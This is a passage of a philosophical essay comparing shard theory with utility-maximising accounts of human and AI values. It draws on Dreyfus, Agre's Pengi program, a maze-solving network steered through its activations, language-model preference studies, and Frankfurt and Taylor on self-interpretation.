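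Thane Ruthenis, another AI alignment writer, tried to fill this gap. He had two intuitions that seemed incompatible, that human values are a contradictory mess that changes with age and culture, and that people are pursuing something stable, which he called flourishing. He thought a theory with only shards made people out to be more rigid than they are. Someone who has given to local charities since childhood may stop within weeks of reading about utilitarianism, although any utilitarian shard would be far too new to outweigh the old one. Someone persuaded that pigs are sentient may give up pork just as quickly.

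Ruthenis therefore added a planner, which looks for plans that satisfy the shards' combined preferences. The planner first has to translate those preferences. In chess, a taste for winning becomes a wish to checkmate the king. A fear of spiders could be a reflex to get rid of or a genuine dislike to respect. A person brought up with strict moral habits might treat them as duties or as useful ways of making people happy. Ruthenis concluded that people are approximately utility maximisers after all, and that they maximise the satisfaction of their shards.

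This explains sudden changes of behaviour better than the bare theory does, but the utility function it recovers has little content. A person can't apply the instruction to satisfy her shards to spiders until someone has decided what her fear of them amounts to. Ruthenis accepts that there are often several valid ways to decide. If so, she had no single utility function to begin with, and her interpretation of her shards helps to produce the one she ends up with.

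### Anything can count as maximising

It may seem pointless to argue about whether people or machines maximise a utility function, because any behaviour at all fits one. Let *h* be a complete description of what the shopper might do in every situation he could face, and let *h*\* be the description that is true of him. Now define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

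He maximises *U* perfectly, but a stone rolling downhill also perfectly maximises a utility function constructed in the same way. This works because *U* can count a donut in the shop and a donut at home as different outcomes and rank them in whatever order fits his behaviour.

If we settle in advance what counts as an outcome, there may be no utility function that fits an agent's choices. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes an agent that has preferences among short courses of events and among long ones, but chooses at random between any short one and any long one. Suppose it prefers one short course, *s*₁, to another, *s*₂. Because it chooses at random between *s*₁ and a long course *l*, a utility function would have to give those two the same number. It would also have to give *s*₂ and *l* the same number, so *s*₁ and *s*₂ would be equal, which contradicts the agent's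 preference for *s*₁.

The dispute is about how an agent stores its values and how they carry over to new situations. Two shoppers might have behaved identically so far, even though one has a stored ranking of health and pleasure and the other has separate shards for donuts and health. At a party unlike any they have been to, the first will do whatever his ranking implies, while the second will be influenced by whichever past situations the party resembles.

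On the AXRP podcast, Pope divided human values into two parts, a tendency to think of certain plans and a capacity to compare them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her out, not of blowing up the building, which would also get her out. The capacity to compare plans looks something like a utility function. But a person whose habits of thought supply only humane plans can manage with a rough ranking, while a machine that searched every possible plan would need a ranking that also rated blowing up the building correctly.

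### How coherent are language models?

Researchers can put the same choice to a language model thousands of times in different settings, which they can't do with a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², chosen so that this formula for the probability of picking *a* over *b* matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

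$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted the formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a circular preference, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity. The models could have failed these tests because the researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance, so the result is more than a redescription.

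But the formula gives each outcome a single average, whatever the model is doing when it chooses. Shard theorists would expect the average to depend on the context too. Plenty of evidence shows that wording matters. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a vote that set individual against group interests. The models chose one of the options 4.3 per cent of the time in the first version and 68.8 per cent in the second. *Framing Matters* (2026) notes that known remedies, such as having a model reason step by step, help only partly or only in some settings. However, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) cautions that a model isn't necessarily inconsistent if it answers two paraphrases differently, because a reader might reasonably take them to mean different things.

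Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the effect of context more directly. They gave five models choices between 50 outcomes, and presented each choice either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' overall rankings barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. We would expect this if the models had something like a stable utility function, at least for large differences such as the one between curing a disease and starting a nuclear war.

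The details were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues compared the five contexts and found that about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio between their utilities across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. These ratios can vary widely when one utility is close to zero, but this affects the median less than the extremes. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

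In a separate experiment on how models rank countries, changing the task affected the rankings far more than paraphrasing did. All five models also shifted in the same direction when they wrote a video script. These results look more like shards than like noise added to a fixed ranking. But Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether a model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user wanted, and a maximiser that aimed to please its user would also write differently for Reddit.

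The same problem affects studies of ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude models to analyse 308,210 conversations in which people asked Claude for something that called for judgement. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response, which is close to Pope and Turner's definition. They found 3,307 values. Claude tended to bring up healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. A few values, such as helpfulness and transparency, appeared in most kinds of task.

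This pattern fits shard theory, but it also fits a single goal pursued by different means. A doctor who cares only about her patients' health will talk to one about salt and to another about sleep. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully determine a model's underlying values from conversations, and that Claude may be biased when it judges Claude.

A model's stated ranking of outcomes may not motivate it in other work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured what seven models preferred, then had them write essays, grant proposals and incident reports and translate from Chinese. Either a preferred or a less preferred outcome depended on the work. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake found no reliable difference in quality. A maximiser that could affect the outcome by working harder should have done better when it had more to gain. But the models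 may already have been doing their best, or may not have believed that anything depended on their work.

It is also unclear whether models become more coherent as they become more capable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

One study defined incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, the tendency to go wrong in different ways each time, rather than bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest, where they were sometimes less coherent, although that trend was noisy.

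This measure can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 25 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06 would have a quarter of the total error, but its incoherence would be 60 per cent. The main commercial models in the study also date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

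The findings of Hägele et al. and Mazeika et al. are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still fail unpredictably in a long task. Neither kind of consistency shows whether a model has shards. A person could behave predictably at work and in a different but equally predictable way at home, without having a single ranking that covered both. A clumsy maximiser with only one goal might fail differently on each attempt.

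## What is gained and lost when the critique is restated as engineering?

Where shard theorists agree with Dreyfus, they mostly restate his points as claims about how learning works. Philip Agre, an AI researcher at MIT in the 1980s, deliberately tried something similar. He turned ideas from Heidegger into programs and later wrote an unusually frank account of how it went.

### Reading philosophy as a specification

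Agre (1997) recounts in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* that he spent his first years as a graduate student unable to think of anything new. Every topic he tried led back to a few techniques that other researchers had already worked out. So he began filling a notebook with episodes from his own day, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit while he washed up, hoping to collect examples of planning, then a central topic in AI. The more he wrote down, the less his days resembled the theories he had learned.

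Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman got him reading *Being and Time*. At first he found it impenetrable, partly because he was "still tacitly attempting to read everything as a specification for a technical mechanism". He notes that phenomenology sounds like mysticism when read that way, because it seems to describe impossible machines. He made progress once he read Heidegger as describing what ordinary activity is like.

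Agre's colleagues said they would believe him if he wrote a better program. He came to think that this reasonable-sounding demand was nearly impossible to meet, because of how AI researchers use words. In a program, "planning" means that the machine assembles a list of steps and then carries them out. When researchers talk about people, they use the same word for any order in what someone does. Anyone who denied that people live by planning therefore seemed to deny that anything organises their behaviour. And if Agre built a program that worked differently, someone could still describe it as planning and say it was nothing new. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, connects this with Agre's larger view that AI is philosophy in mathematical form and that its metaphors are accidents of its history.

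### Pengi and the blocks of ice

Agre's fellow student David Chapman wrote most of Pengi, a program that played a video game in which the player and the opponents kick deadly blocks of ice at one another. A conventional program would have listed every block's position and planned from that list. Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations, after the linguists' term for pointing words such as "this" and "here". It represented a block by its current role, such as "the block I can kick at the nearest opponent". Different blocks filled that role from moment to moment, and the program treated them all the same way. People seem to do something similar with "the cup I'm drinking from", which may be several cups during a party.

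Agre meant this as a rough analogy with Heidegger. The list of blocks and positions corresponds to the present-at-hand, and the role to the ready-to-hand. He later judged that Pengi "did not provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped". The program had an overhead view of its world. It had no body and so no real place in the scene, which meant that anything on the screen might matter at any time, and it had constant trouble keeping up. Agre didn't consider the work wasted, because he thought researchers learn most from a program when it gets stuck, provided they ask which of their assumptions caused the problem.

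In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) admitted that Agre had, in a way, understood readiness-to-hand better than Dreyfus himself had. Dreyfus had taken it to be a class of objects, tools, whereas Agre saw that it concerns what something is for. For example, someone hurrying out of a room is aware only of the way out, not of the door.

Pengi's programmers had decided in advance which roles there were and what to do about each. For example, one rule made Pengi kick a block that came close enough. Pengi learned nothing from playing, so its experience could not change what mattered to it in the next situation. Dreyfus called the approach "a dead end" because it sidestepped the frame problem, the problem of how a machine can tell what matters and what it can ignore when its situation changes.

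### Does shard theory repeat the pattern?

Shard theorists didn't start from Heidegger, so they can't have mistranslated him. Dreyfus's main complaint about Pengi doesn't apply to them either, because in their account a person learns what matters to her, and no designer lists it in advance.

Dreyfus also did not object to mechanisms as such. In a note to the same article, he proposes that Freeman's model of the rabbit needs actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system learns how much reward to expect and another learns how to move. If the rabbit can't get at a carrot, the expected reward drops, and its brain switches to another learned response, such as dragging the carrot. Dreyfus adds that the rabbit does not need to expect any particular goal state. Apart from the prediction of reward, this account is similar to Pope and Turner's account of the baby.

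He did insist that a machine would find the same things significant as people do only if its program included a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pleasures, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of anyone building such a model. Pope and Turner can't take the body for granted when they apply the theory to machines, as they can when they write about people.

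Agre's complaint about vocabulary is harder for shard theorists to avoid. He noticed that AI researchers couldn't understand anyone who denied that knowledge is a model of the world, because they could stretch the word "model" to fit any alternative. Shard theorists say the baby has a world model. If Dreyfus objects that the world is its own best model, they can call whatever makes her turn towards the juice behind her a world model, which leaves him no way to disagree.

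"Shard" can also be used in a narrow or a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a shard is a particular set of circuits that reward strengthened in similar situations. In the broad sense, it is whatever inclined someone to do what she did. Suppose a man's voice softens when he visits a sick friend. The claim that a shard softened it is true by definition in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it is a guess about his brain that could be false. Nobody knows how to check that guess in a person, though Turner and several colleagues found a neural network in which they could check something similar.

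### The mouse and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Turner proposed and supervised the project. Another group, led by Lauro Langosco, had trained the network on 100,000 computer-generated mazes. At each step, the network received a small colour picture of the maze from above and could move the mouse up, down, left or right, or keep it still. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five-square area in the top right corner.

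After training, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, but in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the top right corner, where it had never been rewarded without cheese.

To find out whether this depended on the situation, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divided at some point. They then fitted a formula for the probability *p* that the mouse would get the cheese:

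$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \beta_3 d_3$$

Here *d*₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, *d*₂ is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and *d*₃ is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The fitted *β*₁, *β*₂ and *β*₃ were all negative, so the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was greater. On runs held back from the fitting, the formula was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the formula makes nearly two-fifths fewer errors than that guess.

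Statisticians routinely use this formula to predict yes-or-no outcomes, so its resemblance to the sum of bids in the donut example isn't evidence that bids add up. The result for straight-line distance (*d*₃) is more interesting, because a mouse that simply wanted its reward soon would care how many steps away the cheese was, not how near it looked across a wall. If straight-line distance has its own effect, cheese attracts the mouse partly by being visibly close, much as donuts attract the man in the shop.

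The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Leaving out *d*₃ lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Mini and colleagues also examined thirteen networks, including this one, trained with the cheese confined to corner areas of different sizes. The distance *d*₃ had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all thirteen.

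### Steering the mouse from inside

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, each of which corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In eleven channels, high numbers appeared wherever the cheese was. Mini and colleagues found these channels by eye, then tested whether the network used them by replacing their numbers with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels seem to influence the mouse mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

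The researchers could also redirect the mouse. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to 5.5 often sent it to the matching part of the maze and away from the real cheese. They measured their control by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each move on the shortest path to the target. On mazes 13 squares wide, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably contains other cheese-related circuits that they didn't find. The mouse was also harder to steer to targets far from the usual route to the corner.

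In another experiment, they computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity *h* with and without cheese in the maze:

$$v = h_{\text{with cheese}} - h_{\text{without cheese}}$$

When they subtracted *v* from the network's activity, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding *v* did not have the opposite effect. They made a similar vector for the corner. Adding it strengthened the mouse's tendency to go there, but to their surprise, subtracting it didn't weaken that tendency. They were also surprised that subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together could produce both effects at once.

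### Did they find a shard?

Turner had earlier made an informal prediction of this kind, that an agent trained on mazes with a red exit on the right-hand side would learn both to go right and to go towards red things, and would do each competently when the situation called for it. The mouse's behaviour fits this prediction, and counts against both the idea that the network always pursues one goal and the idea that it chooses between two at random. However, Langosco's group had already reported that such networks head for the corner, and Mini and colleagues chose this one for that reason, to investigate how the behaviour arises.

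It is also doubtful that Mini and colleagues isolated a shard. Most of their edits seem to change where the network registers the cheese rather than how strongly cheese attracts it. They report that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. This may explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the mouse can already see the cheese. A maximiser with a false belief about where the cheese was would also go to the wrong place.

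Pope and Turner need decisions to draw on a learned representation of an object, and the eleven channels are good evidence that they do. A shard would be whatever turns this representation into a bid. The corner vector is a better candidate for a shard, because adding it appears to raise the priority of going to the corner. But if it were simply the strength of a bid, we would expect subtracting it to lower that priority, and it didn't.

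The study has further limits as evidence about human values. The network had a single source of reward, no other agents to interact with and no means of thinking about its own behaviour. Like Pengi, it saw its whole world from above, so it never faced the baby's problem of juice that is behind her and out of view. The study establishes that training with one kind of reward can produce several goals that depend on the situation, but it can't establish whether friendship works the same way.

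Even so, this kind of evidence is hard to get from phenomenology alone. Dreyfus and McDowell couldn't use phenomenology to settle their dispute, because people have to interrupt their absorption to check it. Researchers can substitute one set of a network's channels for another without interrupting the network, and count how many of its moves change.

They can also give "world model" a definite meaning. In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues report that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn linear world models of mazes, meaning that a weighted sum of a network's activity can recover the maze's structure. This finding could have turned out false, unlike the elastic claim Agre complained about. But the paper leaves open whether these structures affect what the network does, and whether anyone could redirect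 it towards other goals.

Work on language models hasn't settled the matter. Researchers have also steered these models by adding vectors to their activity, but this shows only that a model's behaviour can shift in a chosen direction, not that separate shards were competing beforehand. Another group looked inside language models for utilities and found numbers that fitted a single ranking fairly well.

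### What the engineers' concepts leave out

Some critics of AI alignment research think its technical concepts lose what matters about values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for values, which risks reducing complex, culturally situated concepts to choices between two options. A person who prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one may be thinking of a dying patient or of a nervous student, but the recorded choice is the same. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that alignment often becomes utility maximisation, which abstracts values from their "lived context".

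Part of this charge doesn't apply to shard theorists. Pope and Turner define values, don't treat them as choices between pairs, and deny that people have a utility function. They also put context at the centre of their theory, although they mean something narrower by it than lived context. If one of two sisters promised their dying mother that she would look after their brother, and the other sincerely but falsely remembers promising, the same signals may reach the relevant circuits in both of their brains. Shard theory would then place them in the same context, even though only one of them has a promise to keep. Shard theorists can reply that they set out to explain what the sisters will do, and that a false memory moves people as much as a true one. That is a fair reply for a theory of behaviour, but the sister who made the promise would not describe what she values as a memory of promising.

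Wallach and Vallor (2020) raise a different objection in *Moral machines*. They argue that alignment researchers favour concepts that are easy to compute with, such as utility functions, system goals and agent preferences, but that have no ethical significance of their own. We can know that a machine has a goal without knowing whether the goal is decent, whereas calling someone honest or cruel already evaluates her. Wallach and Vallor think advanced AI can be assured to be safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character.

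By this standard, "shard" is no improvement on "preference". A boy whose classmates laugh when he mocks a weaker child may acquire a shard for mockery by the same process that gives another boy a shard for kindness. Pope and Turner would accept this, since they count being drawn to a donut as a value. A causal theory of how values form doesn't have to include a judgment about which of them are good.

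On the other hand, a shard has much in common with a virtue as Aristotle understood it. People acquire both through practice, and both show in how people respond to particular situations. Someone building the kind of machine Wallach and Vallor recommend might therefore learn more from shard theory than from a theory of utility, but would still need another source to learn which dispositions are virtues.

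In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) updates Heidegger's criticism. Shakeri grants that neural networks escape Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules, but argues that they now treat everything as optimisation. A network can put 60 per cent on one interpretation and 40 per cent on another, but it can't recognise that a situation calls for commitment instead of a probability. Shakeri thinks it also can't question what it optimises, because nothing is at stake for it.

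The mouse poses a problem for part of this argument, because training optimised reward but the trained network ignores cheese that would earn it reward. Turner would say that Shakeri has mistaken the aim of the training procedure for an aim of the network. But Shakeri's point about stakes doesn't depend on that mistake, because the network doesn't question its attraction to the corner either. Measuring how often the mouse turns right can't settle the further question of whether anything matters to it.

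### Suggestive names

Turner himself has warned against technical words that seem to answer such questions. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) quotes an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained about programmers naming parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Someone who calls a loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implemented part of understanding.

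Turner lists terms in AI that he thinks mislead people in the same way, including "reward", "utility", "agent" and "value function". He estimates that he probably lost about 3,000 hours to such words. A revised version on his website, *danger of suggestive terminology*, adds "hallucination" and the "reasoning" in "reasoning models". Neither list includes "shard", though one commenter proposed it.

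Another commenter thought Turner should criticise arguments instead of policing language. This commenter was confident that they used "expectation" to mean only a weighted average, whatever the word might suggest to others. If a term misleads someone, a critic should be able to replace it and point to the step that fails. Turner replied that he generally criticises a word only after noticing a mistake in someone's reasoning. That standard seems sensible, and we can apply it to shard theory.

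If we replace "shard" with "G0034" and keep the definition, Pope and Turner's explanation of why a shopper avoids the sweets aisle still works. Their explanation of the mouse works as well as it did before. "Shard" suggests little beyond a fragment, so we lose almost nothing by replacing it. "Bid" suggests more, because we normally think of a bidder as someone who wants what is for sale.

The word "value" fails the test. A man can have a G0034 for donuts without valuing them, and he may wish he had never tasted one. He counts as valuing them only under Pope and Turner's very broad definition of "value", which they state openly. The definition does no harm when they are predicting what he will eat, but it can mislead a reader into concluding that they have explained what it is to value a friend. Part of that conclusion comes from the everyday meaning of the word rather than from the mechanism.

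The maze study has the same weakness. Mini and colleagues write of "goal-motivation circuits", but their findings would look less like motivation if they had called the cheese a yellow patch. The term "context" is a weak point too. McDermott already thought it was "dumb" to call a set of multiple databases CONTEXTS, because the name implied that understanding a sentence in context would be easy.

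One reader suggested that Pope and Turner could replace "shard" with "value" in their main post and lose very little meaning. By McDermott's standard, they should write "shard" and use "value" only where they can show that a shard amounts to one.

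## Does shard theory leave room for people who interpret themselves?

A man who values donuts by Pope and Turner's definition may still disapprove of his craving for them. Philosophers disagree about what such disapproval is. Harry Frankfurt's answer resembles the one shard theorists give, and Taylor developed his own view by criticising Frankfurt's.

### Desires about desires

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt observed that many animals have desires and make choices, and that some even seem to deliberate. He thought people differ from them in also having desires about their desires. Wanting a donut is a first-order desire, and wanting to have or not to have that desire is a second-order desire.

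Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who crave the same drug. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which desire he acts on. Both may take the drug, but only the unwilling addict fails to act on the desire he wanted to act on.

Taylor, in *What is human agency?*, uses Frankfurt's distinction to ask what we attribute to human agents that we wouldn't attribute to animals. He agrees that people evaluate their own desires, but a person can do this for shallow reasons. Suppose a woman is about to spend a month in a town with no decent bakery. She would like to lose her taste for pastries until she gets home, because it would save her annoyance. That is a second-order desire, but she doesn't think worse of herself for liking pastries.

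Gary Watson raised another difficulty in 1975: a second-order desire is still only a desire. If a man wants a donut and also wants not to want it, we need some reason to treat the second desire, rather than the first, as what he really wants. Adding a third-order desire doesn't help, because we would need a reason to favor that one too.

### Weighing and judging

Taylor calls it weak evaluation when someone asks only what she feels like doing or how to fit her desires together. Meijer gives the example of a man on a beach choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream. He picks vanilla because he feels like it, not because vanilla is a worthier flavour. Then he sees a child drowning and drops the ice cream. This is a strong evaluation, because he thinks saving a life is worth more than finishing the cone and would think badly of himself if he preferred the cone.

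Meijer thinks Taylor's most significant change to Frankfurt's theory is the idea that people judge whether a desire is worthy, not just whether it would be desirable to have. They judge emotions, characters and whole ways of life in the same terms. The strength of a desire doesn't determine this judgment, since someone can find a craving overwhelming and still judge it unworthy.

Taylor gives an example similar to the donut, in which a man is trying to stop eating cream cakes. The man may see this as a matter of dignity, because he wants to be someone who isn't ruled by his appetites. Or he may see it as a matter of overall satisfaction, in which case cake isn't worth it because it raises his cholesterol, makes him fat and keeps him from other things he enjoys. Taylor points out that a drug that let him eat cake and stay healthy would completely solve the problem of satisfaction, but no drug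 could let him gorge himself and still be self-disciplined.

Eating cake conflicts with health only because of how bodies happen to work, whereas gorging conflicts with self-discipline because of what self-discipline is. Taylor thinks strong evaluations always involve contrasts of the second kind. For example, nobody could understand what is good about courage without some idea of cowardice.

An economist might reply that self-respect is one more good, which the man weighs against cake as he would weigh his health. With suitable numbers, a utility function would fit everything he does, but those numbers would only measure how much he wants each good. The man also thinks he could be wrong about what self-discipline is worth, and he wouldn't take a change in his tastes as proof that he had been. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor describes the standards for such judgments as "not rendered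 valid by our own desires, inclinations, or choices".

Taylor also claims that nobody could be a fully functioning person without strong evaluation. *Human agents as strong evaluators* describes his argument as transcendental, meaning that it starts from something people can't seriously deny and works back to what that presupposes. He argues that people can't make sense of their lives or decide what to do without thinking of some things as higher than others. Even a utilitarian who officially counts only pleasure regards concern for everyone's happiness as admirable. This plausibly describes how people think, but it doesn't show what goes on in their brains when they do, and a shard theorist could accept all of it while offering a causal explanation.

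### Putting a motive into words

In *Self-interpreting animals*, an essay in the same 1985 collection, Taylor argues that many emotions include a view of the situation. To be afraid of a dog, for example, is to feel that it is dangerous. Some emotions also include a view of oneself. A man can't be ashamed of his voice unless he takes it to reflect on him as a person, and an animal concerned only with survival would have no use for the idea of humiliation. Taylor then argues that the descriptions people accept of such feelings help make the feelings what they are, and that this requires language. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* also connects expressing an emotion with changing how one feels about oneself.

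The man with the cream cakes shows how this might work. Suppose a friend persuades him to stop worrying about his dignity and count calories instead. Taylor thinks his wish to stop is now a different motive, although it still aims at eating less cake. The motive has changed in more than name, because he is now disappointed instead of ashamed when he gives in, would happily take the drug, and has no reason to hold back when the cake is harmless.

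Even if descriptions help to make motives, Taylor denies that a person can become noble by calling himself noble. He thinks a description has to be faithful to a sense of what matters that the person already has but can't fully put into words. If the man says he is dieting for the sake of his dignity, but he cheerfully indulges every other appetite and stops dieting whenever people stop complimenting him, his description doesn't fit. In his essay on the social sciences, Taylor adds that a mistake of this kind is always bad faith, self-delusion or the repression of a feeling, as well as a mismatch between a statement and a fact. By calling his vanity dignity, the man avoids being embarrassed by it, and so he stays vain.

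A self-description is hard to check against something nobody has put into words, especially if accepting the description can change what it describes. Taylor instead compares descriptions with one another. Someone who adopts a new one may see what he had confused or overlooked, and he can count this as progress without claiming to have reached a final truth about himself. This test is reasonable but not enough on its own, because a cult recruit may also feel that he finally sees what he was missing.

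### Bids about bids

Shard theorists can best answer Taylor with the idea of reflective endorsement. As a child's world model improves, it comes to include the child herself. Some of her shards can then bid on plans that would strengthen or weaken other shards. She reflectively endorses a shard if the shards involved in such planning bid to keep it. In *Broad Picture of Human Values*, Ruthenis suggests that some shards can recognise themselves in the world model and bid directly against plans that would eliminate them. A person may resist a change to her personality simply because she likes being that way. She probably doesn't value a drug addiction that way, so she can plan to end it through therapy.

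Shard theory's account is close to Frankfurt's view of second-order desires, with a mechanism added. One shard bids for eating a donut, and another bids for weakening the donut shard. Frankfurt's wanton would be an agent whose shards never bid to change one another.

We can test how much of Taylor's distinction this captures by returning to the invented man who is at home with his bathroom scales in view. His donut shard bids +0.3 and his health shard bids −1.5, so he has about a 23 per cent chance of eating a donut. If he takes Taylor's drug, he knows that donuts can't hurt him, so his health shard bids 0 and the probability rises to about 57 per cent. But suppose the −1.5 comes instead from a shard that grew out of past pride in his self-control and depends on the concept of self-control in the way the juice shard depends on the concept of juice. Then the drug doesn't change this bid, and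 the probability stays at about 23 per cent.

Shard theorists can therefore distinguish someone who is weighing the consequences of gorging himself from someone who thinks it is beneath him. The bid against gorging is, by itself, only a push to do less of it. But a shard makes a bid only when a thought activates it, and that thought can be about anything the person can think about, including his own dignity.

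However, other shards would pass the same test. Imagine a man whose father sneered at anyone who ate sweet things. He still flinches at the sight of a donut, with or without the drug, but he sees nothing unworthy in eating one and thinks his father was a bully. His shard might also bid −1.5.

A shard theorist would say that this man doesn't endorse the flinch, because his other shards bid to get rid of it. That handles the example, but keeping a shard isn't the same as approving of it. A man might keep his vanity because it gets him to the gym, while thinking it ridiculous. On the shard theorists' definition, he endorses it. He is like the woman who wanted to lose her taste for pastries for a month, since both judge a desire by how convenient it is to have. Watson's objection applies here too. An alcoholic's shard for drinking may be sophisticated enough to bid for its own survival, but that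 doesn't show that he really values drinking.

Shard theorists do better at explaining how a description can change a motive. Thoughts are part of the context that activates a shard, so a man who calls his snack pathetic may activate shards that would otherwise have stayed inactive. His thoughts also affect which tendencies reward strengthens. Turner describes seeing a friend's compliment on something he wrote. If he thinks only that his friend approves of him, he expects to become keener on approval. So he deliberately thinks about the careful work that earned the compliment, hoping that reward will strengthen his tendency to work carefully. He admits that he is acting on a hunch. If he is right, the same compliment can lead to different motives depending on how he describes it to himself.

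Turner also has an account of self-deception. In his example, Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. Her shards for pleasing Rick favour any plan in which she converts, but her other values would oppose converting just to please him. So she finds herself thinking that going to church would be respectful, or that church is interesting. She goes, enjoys Rick's approval and gradually acquires a religion shard. One commenter objected that shards are supposed to share a world model, so the shards that oppose conversion should have access to the prediction that the plan leads to it. Turner replied that some planning may be unconscious, and that some shards may not have access to it.

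On this account, Alice misinterprets herself and the misinterpretation changes her, which is part of what Taylor claimed. But suppose that ten years later she finds a reverence in church that she has felt on mountains since childhood and never had a name for. Turner can explain how her religion shard grew out of an excuse. Taylor cares about a separate question, which is whether she now understands herself better than she did as an atheist.

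### Pride and approval

Shard theorists could also reply that strong evaluation is itself a learned influence. People learn to call things noble or disgusting, and reward shapes when they do it. Byrnes gives a detailed version of this reply, although he doesn't find shard theory's own explanation satisfying. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he proposes that people have an inborn "Approval Reward". When a woman and her friend are paying attention to each other, she feels good if her friend is pleased and bad if her friend is displeased. The effect spreads to times when she is alone and imagines what her friend would think. The reward responds to her thoughts as well as her actions, so she can feel proud or ashamed of wanting something. Byrnes thinks people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds.

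He contrasts this with an agent that has only ordinary goals. If getting something is good, wanting it is usually good too, because wanting it makes the agent more likely to get it. This agent's desires about its desires would match its desires, so it would rarely want candy while wishing that it didn't. People often have such conflicts, according to Byrnes, because approval gives them a separate source of motivation. Approval also explains how someone can enjoy saving up for a car, since she feels proud of herself months before she can drive it.

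Byrnes's proposal explains why the thought "this is beneath me" has emotional force. It also allows for pride that doesn't start with other people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of someone who is proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses. She may have started because the cool older kids at school liked them, or she may have loved the films so much that they became part of how she sees herself.

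However, people can think an act is worth doing even when those they admire would disapprove. A nurse may report a dangerous surgeon because she thinks keeping quiet would be shameful, although everyone she admires will despise her for it. Byrnes could say that she is imagining the approval of someone else, perhaps someone fictional. But if we have to pick her idols to fit her judgement, then her judgement explains whose approval she wants, not the other way round. Byrnes does allow that approval isn't the only source of the desires people endorse.

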